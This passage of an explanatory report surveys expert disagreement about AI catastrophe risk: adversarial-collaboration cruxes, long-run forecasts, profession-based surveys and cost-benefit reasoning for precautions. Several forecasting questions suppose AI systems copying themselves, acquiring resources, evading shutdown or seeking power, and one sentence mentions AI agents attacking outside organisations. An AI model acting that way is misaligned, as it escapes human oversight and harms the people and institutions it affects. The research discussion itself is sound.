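Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions on which each person spent about ten minutes, and chose four for about an hour of thought each. The table shows the groups' median answers to some of them. Because every figure is a separate median, the figures in a row may not average out to the group's overall estimate.

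| What happens by 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
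| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous unsolved mathematics problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The question about METR (then called ARC Evals) did the most to narrow the disagreement. Of the 121 possible pairs of a concerned participant and a sceptic, 49 had one of the two versions of this question as their best crux. Answering it would not bring the two groups to a view halfway between theirs, though. A yes would make the sceptics ten times as worried, but they would still put the risk at only 1%, and they thought a yes very unlikely. Most of the expected narrowing comes from a no, which would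 somewhat reassure the concerned group because years of progress had not produced these abilities.

The benefit also varied widely between pairs. Riley, from the concerned group, put the probability of a yes at 55%, and the sceptic Flint put it at 1%. Because they disagreed so much about what METR would find, the answer would remove about 23% of their disagreement by the report's measure. For many other pairs the answer would make no difference, and a few pairs would end up further apart.

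One question was whether alignment researchers would halve their risk estimates. Riley put the risk at 30%, and would lower that to 15% if they did but raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, put it at one in a billion and would keep that estimate either way. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't change their minds, so the most likely result is a wider gap between Riley and Claire.

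Each group's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would take such a change as a sign that important new evidence had appeared, and doubt that the result shows deference. But the trust did not extend far beyond each group. The median sceptic would learn nothing if alignment researchers changed their minds, and the median concerned participant would learn a little, worth 0.43% of a crystal ball, if superforecasters did.

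The groups' other cruxes also differed. The concerned participants cared most about whether researchers could solve alignment. The sceptics wanted to know whether anyone would develop technology capable of killing everyone, and whether AI systems would seek power in practice, for example by swinging an election without human instructions. Answering one group's questions would therefore often do little to persuade the other.

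Some popular topics turned out to be poor cruxes. Growth of 4% a year would not change either group's median estimate of the risk, partly because the United States has grown that fast before. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%, a gap much like the one between optimistic and doubtful economists. But when the organisers asked what such growth would mean for the risk, ten of the 22 said it would be higher, eight said lower and four saw no difference. Some thought it would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. An economist and a computer scientist could therefore agree about growth and still disagree about whether it should raise or lower their estimates of catastrophe.

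By October 2026, none of the questions had reached its deadline, which is 2030 for all except the one about growth by 2070. Some could resolve as yes early, but for the METR question, evaluators would have to conclude that leading models have all three abilities, in real conditions or a close simulation. The recent incidents in which AI agents attacked outside organisations are relevant to several of the questions but do not by themselves resolve any.

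### Why the groups came closer on the next thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over a much longer period. They included extinction, whether AI causes it on purpose, by accident or through human misuse. They also included the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a scale of 0 to 10. The medians were:

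| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

In the last row, the concerned group's forecasts imply a 40% chance of a very bad outcome, and the sceptics' forecasts imply 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) presents this as one of the project's most thought-provoking findings, because even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the long run.

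Two changes to the question produced the agreement. For an existential catastrophe by 2100, the odds implied by the groups' final medians differ about 200-fold. Including less extreme harms by the same date reduces the ratio to between six and seven, and also extending the period to 1,000 years reduces it to about one and a half. In percentage points, however, the broader definition widens the gap from 20 to 27, and the longer period then narrows it to 10.

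The broader definition matters because sceptics doubted that AI would kill everyone, but not that it could do great harm. They put the chance of human misuse of AI causing a collapse in well-being by 2100 at 4%, compared with the concerned group's 2%.

The longer period matters because the groups expected similar AI capabilities but disagreed widely about how quickly change would follow. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But when the organisers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045, the median sceptic said 2450, and three sceptics said it never would.

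Sceptics expected such a long delay for several reasons. A few important tasks might still need people after AI could do the rest, much as self-driving cars still struggle with unusual situations. Machines might be slow to acquire the physical skills they would need to control resources in the real world. Companies or governments might also decide not to use powerful AI widely because it cost too much or seemed unsafe. The median sceptic gave this outcome about a 20% chance by 2100, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

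The figures of 40% and 30% probably overstate how much the groups agreed. The median sceptic gave a higher chance of avoiding all these outcomes than at least three quarters of the concerned group did. The medians are also only loosely consistent, because the sceptics' chances for the three periods add up to about 40%, not 30%. People who expect most of the danger before 2100 also have a reason to act quickly that people who expect it over many centuries do not.

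### Objections and replies

With only 22 participants, one or two unusual people could change a group's median. Rosenberg and colleagues kept the project small so that participants could engage deeply, and they concede that chance could account for much of the ranking of the questions. They also found large disagreements within each group, so participants held many views of AI risk, not just two.

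The range of disciplines was narrow too. Most of the sceptics were generalist forecasters, and the concerned participants came largely through the networks of Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement. Economists and philosophers did not form groups of their own. The organisers looked for people who disagreed strongly and could explain themselves well, rather than a cross-section of academic fields. They mention professional training as one possible cause of the disagreement, alongside personality and social incentives, but they did not test it. An economist and a computer scientist might disagree over quite different cruxes.

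Several questions were also ambiguous, including the strongest one. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the report on LessWrong, a reader asked what evading shutdown meant. It could mean that when someone switches off one copy of an AI, the others start a new one, or that the AI breaks into secure private computing centres, which is far harder. A sceptic in the project had similarly noted that an AI might have all three abilities in only a weak form.

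Rosenberg and colleagues accept that people may have pictured different events. When asked about an AI that resists shutdown, a worried person might imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might imagine something that only technically meets the definition. Their answers would differ even if they would react identically to the same event. The researchers say clearer wording would reduce this problem but not remove it.

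A more serious weakness is that people may not know how they would react. The organisers asked twice about a pair of AI disasters, the second ten times as deadly or costly as the first. The concerned participants' median estimate of the risk after such disasters was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, well above their usual figure, but 17% when they spent an hour, which was below it. Individual answers in the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also said new AI policies would not change their estimates much, yet some lowered them during the project because policymakers had started taking notice. If people cannot predict their own reactions, an expected narrowing of one percentage point is too small to take literally.

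Readers of the summary on the Effective Altruism Forum discussed why the concerned group relied so much on long theoretical arguments. One suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because the historical record favours the other side. Another agreed that this was probably the reason, but said it doesn't make such arguments more reliable. This second reader thought that if a long argument fails to persuade intelligent people with a good forecasting record, it is probably not good enough to overcome the poor record of such arguments in general. The same reader thought the concerned participants had more reason to be biased, because they would be among the most important people in history if they were right. But the superforecasters' record covers only short-range questions, so their doubts are weaker evidence here.

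### From single questions to trees

The organisers asked about each crux separately, although the answers are connected. If AI systems can evade shutdown, they are probably also more likely to write and release other AI systems without permission. So the study cannot show how much the participants would change their views if several surprising things happened together.

To address this problem, the institute's Conditional Trees project uses forecasts from AI experts to build a tree of conditional probabilities that is as informative as possible about AI risk. Those experts also supplied some of the candidate cruxes in the 2023 collaboration.

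Suppose, for example, that someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, and the first question in the tree is whether evaluators will find by 2030 that AI can copy itself and evade shutdown.

- **Yes (25% likely).** The estimate rises to 35%. The next question is whether governments will keep such systems off the market. If they do, which is 40% likely, the estimate falls to 20%, and if they don't, it rises to 45%.
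- **No (75% likely).** The estimate falls to 15%. The question about governments now matters much less, and it makes more sense to ask whether AI has started to make itself far more efficient.

The tree shows that the question about governments matters mainly on one branch, which a single list of cruxes would hide. It also shows which combination of events would alarm this person most. But each extra level doubles the number of final estimates, so a tree three questions deep has eight. Many of these estimates depend on unlikely combinations of events, and the 2023 participants found it hard to say how they would react to even a single event.

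### Adversarial collaboration in other fields

Most adversarial collaborations are scientific projects in which opponents design an experiment together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked 87 former participants in 18 projects, mainly in psychology and economics, about their experience, and 29 people from 13 projects replied. Some said they had changed their minds, but participants rarely abandoned their original theory and more often came away with a more nuanced understanding of the problem. Most found these projects harder than ordinary research, but serious conflicts were rare, and many thought the results were better.

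These figures probably make the method look better than it is, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied and respondents were describing their own open-mindedness. Tetlock and Clark have also taken part in such collaborations. If people rarely gave up their theories even in this favourable sample, the small change in views in the AI project looks less unusual.

Opponents in scientific collaborations can collect new data, an advantage the AI project lacked. One team told Isch and colleagues that it had found a choice in its own analysis that partly explained why its results contradicted the rival model. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, rigidity-of-extremes, or symmetry*, Bowes and colleagues (2025) used two studies with a total of 6,181 Americans to test three rival claims about who changes their beliefs least in response to evidence: people on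 the political right, people at both extremes, or neither. According to the paper's subtitle, the answer depends on the question. More recently, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, used AI to help opposing scientists work on a dispute about how strongly members of minorities stand out.

Participants in the AI project agreed that METR's findings would matter, but they could not run the test themselves. They spent two months exchanging arguments that most of them could already summarise, and the evidence they asked for may not arrive until 2030.

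## Whether disagreement follows disciplinary lines

Economists and computer scientists argue about AI in very different ways, but surveys that compare the professions directly mostly find that their forecasts differ less than their arguments do. A typical economist and a typical AI specialist often give similar answers, while two economists picked at random may disagree widely.

### Differences between groups and within them

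Statisticians measure the spread of a set of answers by its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. They can split the variance into a part from differences between groups and a part from differences within them. Suppose two economists expect annual growth of 1% and 5%, and two computer scientists expect 3% and 7%.

- The overall mean is 4%. The four people are 3, 1, 1 and 3 points away from it, and the squares of those distances average 5, which is the total variance.
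- The economists' mean is 3% and the computer scientists' is 5%. Each is 1 point from the overall mean, so the variance between groups is 1.
- Everyone is 2 points from the mean of their own group, so the variance within groups is 4.

Here, profession accounts for a fifth of the variance in forecasts. The computer scientists expect faster growth on average, but anyone who guessed a person's forecast from their profession would often guess badly.

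### A survey about the American economy

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared the forecasts of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Of the AI experts, 27 worked at AI companies and 25 did policy research at think tanks and similar organisations. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. Its main questions were about growth, work and inequality, not extinction, so it is only indirect evidence about AI risk.

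Respondents gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030:

- Slow progress: AI is a useful assistant. It can write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- Moderate progress: AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
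- Rapid progress: AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory.

The descriptions cover what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people do it today, but not how widely firms will use it.

On average, economists gave slow AI progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. Economists and AI experts gave nearly the same chance of at least moderate progress, 61% and 62% respectively, while the public gave it 59% and superforecasters 55%.

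The next table shows each group's median forecasts. In each cell, the first figure is the overall forecast and the second is the forecast if progress is rapid. The last column is the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Group | Yearly growth, 2025–2029 | Yearly growth, 2045–2049 | Adults in the labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.5% | 58.3% / 55.0% |
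| AI experts | 2.5% / 3.7% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 60.0% / 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 58.2% / 54.6% |
| General public | 2.4% / 3.5% | 2.8% / 4.5% | 60.0% / 57.7% |

Growth was about 2.4% a year when the survey began, so most respondents expected little change. If progress is rapid, the economists' forecasts imply that the economy will be 25% larger in 2050 than they otherwise expect. That is a big difference, but no group forecast anything close to the 30% yearly growth that some advocates of explosive growth discuss.

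The labour force figures need more care because the population is ageing. In January 2025, 62.6% of adults were in the labour force. Economists expect 61% by 2030, or about 59% with rapid AI progress. By 2050, they expect the rate to fall to 59.2% even if AI progress is slow. Karger and colleagues attribute the remaining drop to 55.0%, roughly 10 million people, to AI.

Economists explained in writing why capable AI might change so little. Many noted that firms took decades to benefit from electricity and personal computers. Others mentioned trade wars, the ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that the fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect major scientific breakthroughs before 2030. Some of them doubted that American GDP would still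 be a useful measure in such a world.

The survey may have made the groups look more alike than they are. It displayed past growth rates prominently next to the questions, which could have drawn everyone's answers towards those rates.

### Similar groups with divided members

For growth up to 2029 with rapid progress, the four medians lie between 3.3% and 3.7%. The middle half of the economists' answers covers a wider range, from 2.9% to 4.5%, and the middle half of the AI experts' answers runs from 3.0% to 6.0%.

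Combining the economists' and AI experts' forecasts also adds almost nothing to the spread. For growth in 2045–2049, the standard deviation is about 2.2 points among economists, 2.3 among AI experts and 2.2 for both together. Much of this spread comes from each person's own uncertainty. Still, if the two professions had expected very different futures, the combined figure would be clearly higher than the other two.

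AI experts and economists agree least about the scenario in which AI progresses rapidly. In that scenario, the median AI expert expects growth of 5.3% in 2045–2049, while the median economist expects 3.5%. This 1.8-point gap is wider than the range of the middle half of economists' answers, 3.0% to 4.5%. Profession therefore seems to affect forecasts more when people consider the long-run effects of very capable AI, which are also the effects that matter most for AI risk.

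People with similar forecasts can also want different policies. The public's forecasts were close to the economists', but 57.1% of the public supported a government job guarantee, compared with 13.7% of economists. A majority in every group supported retraining for workers who lose their jobs to automation.

### Do people disagree about AI or about its effects?

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Cunningham (2025) collected published forecasts going back to 2023, including a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to yearly growth and an estimate of 2.8 points by three economists. He concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". In his view, forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and less about how quickly firms will adopt it or how well it can replace human services.

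Karger and colleagues could test this, because each respondent had given both a probability of rapid progress and a growth forecast for that case. They illustrate their method with two invented forecasters:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8% | 2% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% |

A and B disagree mainly about AI. Overall, A expects growth of 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4%, and B expects 2.76%. If B accepted only A's 40%, B's forecast would rise to 3.84%, which closes about two thirds of the gap. If B instead accepted only A's growth figures, the forecast would fall to 2.6%, and the gap would widen slightly.

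The full method also counts each forecaster's own uncertainty. In the example, both allow for a standard deviation of 0.9 points around their growth figure for rapid progress and 0.6 points around the other one. The contribution of their disagreement about AI can be worked out in three steps:

1. Combine their growth figures. Growth averages 7.6% with rapid progress and 2.24% without it. A counts for four times as much as B in the first average, having given rapid progress four times the probability.
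2. Apply each person's probability to these shared averages. A's 40% gives growth of 4.38%, and B's 10% gives 2.78%.
3. Measure the spread. Each result is 0.8 points from their midpoint, which makes a variance of about 0.65. The total variance in the example is about 6.05, so disagreement about AI accounts for 11% of it.

The table compares the example with the economists' real forecasts.

| Source of variance | Example | Growth, 2025–2029 | Growth, 2045–2049 | Labour force, 2050 |
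|---|---|---|---|---|
| People disagree about how likely rapid progress is | 11% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| People disagree about what a given level of AI would do | 3% | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each person is unsure whether progress will be rapid | 78% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Each person is unsure what a given level of AI would do | 8% | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |

Among economists, disagreement about the effects of AI accounts for more than 50 times as much of the variance in near-term growth forecasts as disagreement about AI progress. The pattern is the same for AI experts, superforecasters and the public. AI experts are especially divided about work, and disagreement about the effects of AI accounts for 62% of the variance in their labour force forecasts for 2050.

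Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* quotes a summary that attributes a different figure, 5.2% of the variance, to "disagreement about AI capabilities themselves". The figure matches the paper's 5.1% apart from rounding, but the description is wrong. Almost all of the 5.2% comes from individual economists' uncertainty about whether progress will be rapid, and only 0.3% comes from disagreement between them. Most of the other 95% is also uncertainty that an economist would still have if everyone else agreed with them, rather than disagreement about economics.

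The 0.3% is so small partly because these economists don't expect rapid progress to change growth very much. The contribution of disagreement about AI is

variance of people's probabilities × (difference in growth between the scenarios)²

The study's figures imply that the economists, as a group, expect growth to be about one percentage point higher with rapid progress than without it. If they had expected it to be ten percentage points higher and given the same probabilities, disagreement about AI would have contributed a hundred times as much as it does now, or about twice what disagreement about effects currently contributes.

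Cunningham and Karger et al. may therefore both be right about the forecasts they studied. Shenk compares published estimates of added annual growth that range from 0.1% to 30%. Someone who expects AI to bring 30% growth and someone who doubts that such AI is coming may disagree mostly about AI. Karger et al. concede that their survey may have missed the people who expect the fastest progress.

The second row of the table may also include some disagreement about AI. Two people who both imagine rapid progress could differ on whether robots will be as capable as software. The method would treat any resulting difference in their forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this had little effect, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in software and slower progress in robotics.

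The method also merges slow and moderate progress into a single case, although economists disagreed widely about which was more likely. A quarter of them gave slow progress a chance of 16.8% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. But the median growth forecasts for the two cases are only 0.6 percentage points apart, so moving from 16.8% to 60% would change expected growth by about a quarter of a point, which is too little to overturn the result.

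The result less clearly applies to extinction, which depends on an AI system's goals and people's ability to control it, as well as on its abilities. The 2022 tournament provides some evidence that the result does apply, because most of the gap between AI experts and superforecasters remained when both assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070.

### Where the professions differ

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a three-year survey, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers answer new questions every month, as do superforecasters and members of the public. After the first three rounds, the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported no systematic differences between the four professions. The experts differed more from other people. The median expert expected much less progress than the leaders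 of the top AI companies do, and much faster progress than the public did.

Readers of that announcement found that the Forecasting Research Institute had misreported a question about AI scenarios. The question asked panellists to predict how others would judge the state of AI. The institute corrected the post and the report. The mistake affected what the percentages meant, but it does not undermine the comparison between professions, because they all answered the same question.

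In February 2026 the panel answered a shorter version of the economic survey. The results, which Karger and colleagues include in an appendix, show a larger difference between economists and computer scientists. The table gives medians, with the middle half of the answers in brackets.

| Panel group | Chance of rapid progress | Growth expected, 2025–2029 | Growth if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
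| 54 economists | 20% | 2.5% | 3.0% (2.8% to 4.8%) |
| 126 AI industry and policy experts | 23% | 2.5% | 4.0% (3.0% to 6.0%) |
| 51 computer scientists | 15% | 3.0% | 5.0% (3.5% to 9.3%) |

The computer scientists thought rapid progress less likely than the economists did, but they expected it to have a larger effect. At least three quarters of them expected higher growth than the median economist did. A quarter expected growth of 9.3% or more, which most economists would consider extraordinary.

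This is roughly what one would expect from how the two disciplines argue. An economist asks how long firms took to adopt earlier technologies, while a computer scientist may assume that people will use a machine once it works. Growth is the economists' subject, which could be a reason to defer to them, but their expertise comes from studying technologies that could not do most human work. Computer scientists may doubt that those technologies are a good guide to AI.

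The panel's economists also considered rapid progress twice as likely as the median economist in the main survey did, yet both expected 2.5% growth up to 2029. For 2045–2049, the panel's economists expected 3.0%, half a percentage point more than those in the main survey. Karger and colleagues suggest that opinions may have changed over the winter or that the samples may differ. Within the main survey, economists who gave rapid progress a higher probability than most tended to expect slightly faster growth, but their forecasts overlapped a great deal with those of the other economists.

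Neither project recruited philosophers as a separate group, so these surveys cannot show whether philosophers' forecasts differ from everyone else's.

### Divisions within a discipline

Computer scientists who work on AI safety are far more worried than other computer scientists. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with these average results:

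| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and industry staff mostly agree, while safety researchers differ from both groups on every statement. The respondents also seem less polarised than public arguments about AI. Overall, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

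Field finds that opinions form two clusters. People who see AI as a tool that its owners can control tend to think the risks are overstated and to want AGI sooner. Others see future AI as an agent that may develop drives of its own, and they want more caution. The first group knew less about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never come across the term "instrumental convergence", or had only heard of it. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which is inconsistent with that figure.)

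Field suggests that clearer explanations of such concepts would help people communicate about safety. But the survey cannot show that unfamiliarity makes people less worried. Worry could instead lead people to learn the concepts, since those who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety than those who consider the danger far-fetched. The terms also come from a particular community, so someone who knows "coherent extrapolated volition", an idea about what humanity would want if it knew more, has probably spent time among people who worry about AI.

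Other evidence suggests that learning the arguments changes few minds. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration studied the case for concern at length but hardly changed their estimates.

Field's sample is also small and uneven. He emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten replied. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them had taken part in a Cambridge fellowship that Field also belonged to. They may share friends and reading lists, so their answers are weak evidence about safety researchers in general.

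A survey by the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found even stronger opinions in a single department. It asked 50 researchers and experts how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg gave the highest answers, 60% to 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak.

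These three people work at the same university and may have influenced each other, and nothing in mathematics obviously leads to an estimate of 70%. Their views therefore don't show that mathematicians in general fear AI.

Some of the Nordic experts said that too little is known to give an estimate. Most surveys have no good way to count such people. If 20 out of 50 experts refuse to give a number, the median describes only the other 30, who may be unusually confident. Those who refuse are expressing an opinion about standards of argument, similar to the view that these probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. If disciplines differ in how willing their members are to guess, comparing medians would miss one of the most important differences between them.

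### Do people choose a field because of their views?

Even a clear difference between professions would not show that training had caused it, because people may choose a profession based partly on views they already hold. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 computer science students are very worried about AI, and that 30% of the worried students and 1% of the others go into safety research. Then 30 of the 39 safety researchers (77%) would be very worried, compared with about 7% of the students who chose something else, even if nobody had changed their mind.

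The same could happen in economics. A student who believes that institutions and markets absorb new technologies gradually may choose growth economics, while someone who expects machines to transform everything within a decade may prefer to build them. AI companies attract people who think AI will matter a great deal, but some of those who consider it extremely dangerous will refuse to work there. Staff at these companies could therefore give fewer very low and very high estimates of the risk than a broader group would.

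A survey of people's opinions can't show whether they chose safety research after studying the evidence carefully or because of a friend or a science fiction novel. Agreement among specialists is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because people who disagreed may never have entered the field.

People also choose whether to answer surveys. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts and used the answers of 121, or about 2.5%. They had hoped for 50 well-known economists, such as Nobel prize winners, but only two ended up in the final sample. The economists who replied were younger and more often European than those invited, and the researchers corrected for this. They could not correct for opinions about AI, because they did not know what the other experts thought.

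A better study would ask students for their estimates before they specialise and again some years later. If future economists and future safety researchers already disagreed, selection would explain the difference. If they began with similar views and later diverged, training or colleagues would be the more likely cause. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel follows the same people for three years, but its experts had chosen their professions before it began.

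## Agreeing on what to do without agreeing on the risk

Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% can support the same precaution if it demands little relative to what it achieves. As precautions become more demanding, the first person will stop supporting them long before the second does. Researchers have also tried to cooperate without comparing estimates, through joint statements, scientific reports and work on shared problems.

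### How cheap is cheap enough?

A precaution is worth its cost to anyone who believes that

chance of catastrophe × share of that chance removed × loss ≥ cost

Suppose the catastrophe is extinction and a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk. Each life can be valued at $10 million, the figure Charles Jones uses. If someone puts the risk at 1%, the measure lowers each person's chance of dying by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $10,000 per person. If they put it at 20%, the reduction is 2 points, worth $200,000 per person. The lowest risk estimate that justifies the measure is its cost per person divided by $1 million.

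| One-off cost per person | Lowest estimate that justifies it | Person at 1% | Person at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.01% | Support | Support |
| $1,000 | 0.1% | Support | Support |
| $10,000 | 1% | Indifferent | Support |
| $50,000 | 5% | Oppose | Support |
| $200,000 | 20% | Oppose | Indifferent |
| $300,000 | 30% | Oppose | Oppose |

The two part at $10,000 and agree again only above $200,000, when both should refuse.

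On this reasoning, the gap between the groups in the 2022 tournament matters less. The median superforecaster, who put the risk at 0.38%, should accept a cost of up to $3,800, and the median AI expert, who put it at 3%, should accept up to $30,000. Both should therefore support a measure that costs each American $3,800, or about $1.3 trillion in total. But no realistic cost would be acceptable to everyone. Claire, the sceptic in the 2023 collaboration who put the risk at one in a billion, should pay no more than a tenth of a cent.

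The example assumes that everyone agrees on how well the measure works, but people often disagree. A worried researcher who puts the risk at 20% might think that a very capable AI would get round the measure, so that it removes only 0.5% of the risk. The measure would then be worth $10,000 to that researcher, the same as to someone who puts the risk at 1% and expects the measure to remove a tenth of it. Someone who thinks the measure would increase the risk, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor fear some restrictions on AI would, should refuse it at any price.

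Researchers who disagree about AI risk can more easily agree on a measure if it has other benefits. For example, if better defences against cyberattacks cost $200 per person and prevent $300 per person in losses from ordinary crime, they are worth having even if the risk of extinction is zero.

People can disagree as much about a measure's cost as about the risk, especially if the measure is drastic. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that countries halt dangerous advances in AI but keep current, safe applications. Suppose, for illustration, that a ten-year halt would halve the risk and cost people a tenth of their consumption each year. An American who consumes $40,000 a year would lose $40,000 in total, and the threshold would be 0.8%. Even the person who puts the risk at 1% should narrowly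 accept the halt. But if AI would otherwise have raised growth from 2% to 10% a year, the halt would cost about $250,000 in lost consumption, and the threshold would be about 5%. So two people with the same estimate of the risk could disagree about a halt because only one expects explosive growth.

### Paying for the option to act later

Someone who opposes a halt today may still have good reason to make one possible. Suppose the person at 1% sees a 4% chance that new evidence will raise her estimate to 20%, and otherwise expects it to fall to about 0.2%, which keeps the average at 1%. She would reject the table's $50,000 measure now, but if her estimate rose to 20%, the measure would be worth $200,000 to her, a net gain of $150,000. A 4% chance of that gain is worth $6,000, so she should pay up to that much for the ability to decide later.

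In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies made a proposal of this kind, asking the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) examined the employees' case in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* and made 23 recommendations they call "low-regret", meaning the measures should be worth having even if the worst fears prove wrong.

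An option is worth having only if the evidence arrives in time to use it, and many worried researchers doubt it will. Some sceptics worry instead that a government with the power to slow AI down would use it without good evidence.

Measures that reveal what AI companies are doing avoid much of this conflict, because they cost little and produce evidence that both sides want. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The interviewees disagreed about whether to expect explosive growth in AI's abilities and whether regulators should set red lines, but almost all favoured measures to increase transparency.

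### Agreements without a shared theory

In the 1990s the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "incompletely theorised agreement" for a decision that people accept for different reasons. Judges, for instance, can agree that a defendant deserves a new trial without agreeing on what makes a trial fair, so none of them has to give up their own view of fairness.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI policy. They recommend it when a disagreement looks unlikely to end soon and people urgently need to deal with a shared practical problem. Their main historical example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose supporters did not share a philosophy. People can also set aside disagreements over standards of argument, such as whether the failures of present AI systems are small-scale versions of future dangers.

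The two researchers suggest several policies that people could support for different reasons. One person may want scientists to be careful about publishing AI research because criminals could use it now, and another because it might help someone build dangerous systems later. Limits on AI tools that shape what citizens see and believe would protect privacy today and make it harder for one generation of rulers to impose its values on all later ones.

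Stix and Maas compare earlier technologies to argue that unity helps researchers influence policy. In the 1950s and 1960s, technical and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems kept to a few concrete policy goals and built links with policymakers and Soviet scientists. Their work helped prepare the 1972 treaty limiting such systems. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, became known in the early 2000s for a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, and missed a chance to influence how governments handled the technology. These cases make the argument plausible, but two or three chosen examples can't show that unity caused the different outcomes.

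Stix and Maas acknowledge drawbacks to this approach. Nobody has examined the underlying disagreement, so nobody knows when the agreement will break down. Agreeing quickly on one policy can also cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to prefer another. And people may agree only on a phrase like "responsible AI development", which almost any company can claim to support. A certification scheme with named safety tests is more specific, because a company can pass or fail it.

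Conflict is especially likely to return when money is short, because people can agree that two projects are worthwhile without agreeing on which should come first. Suppose one project would remove a thousandth of the risk of extinction from AI, and another would stop employers' software from rejecting job applicants unfairly. Each costs $50 per person. By the earlier method, the extinction project is worth $100 to someone who puts the risk at 1% and $2,000 to someone who puts it at 20%. If both people value the hiring project at $500, they will sign a statement in favour of both projects. But if there is money for only one, the person at 1% will choose the hiring project and the person at 20% will choose the extinction project.

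### Short statements with many signatures

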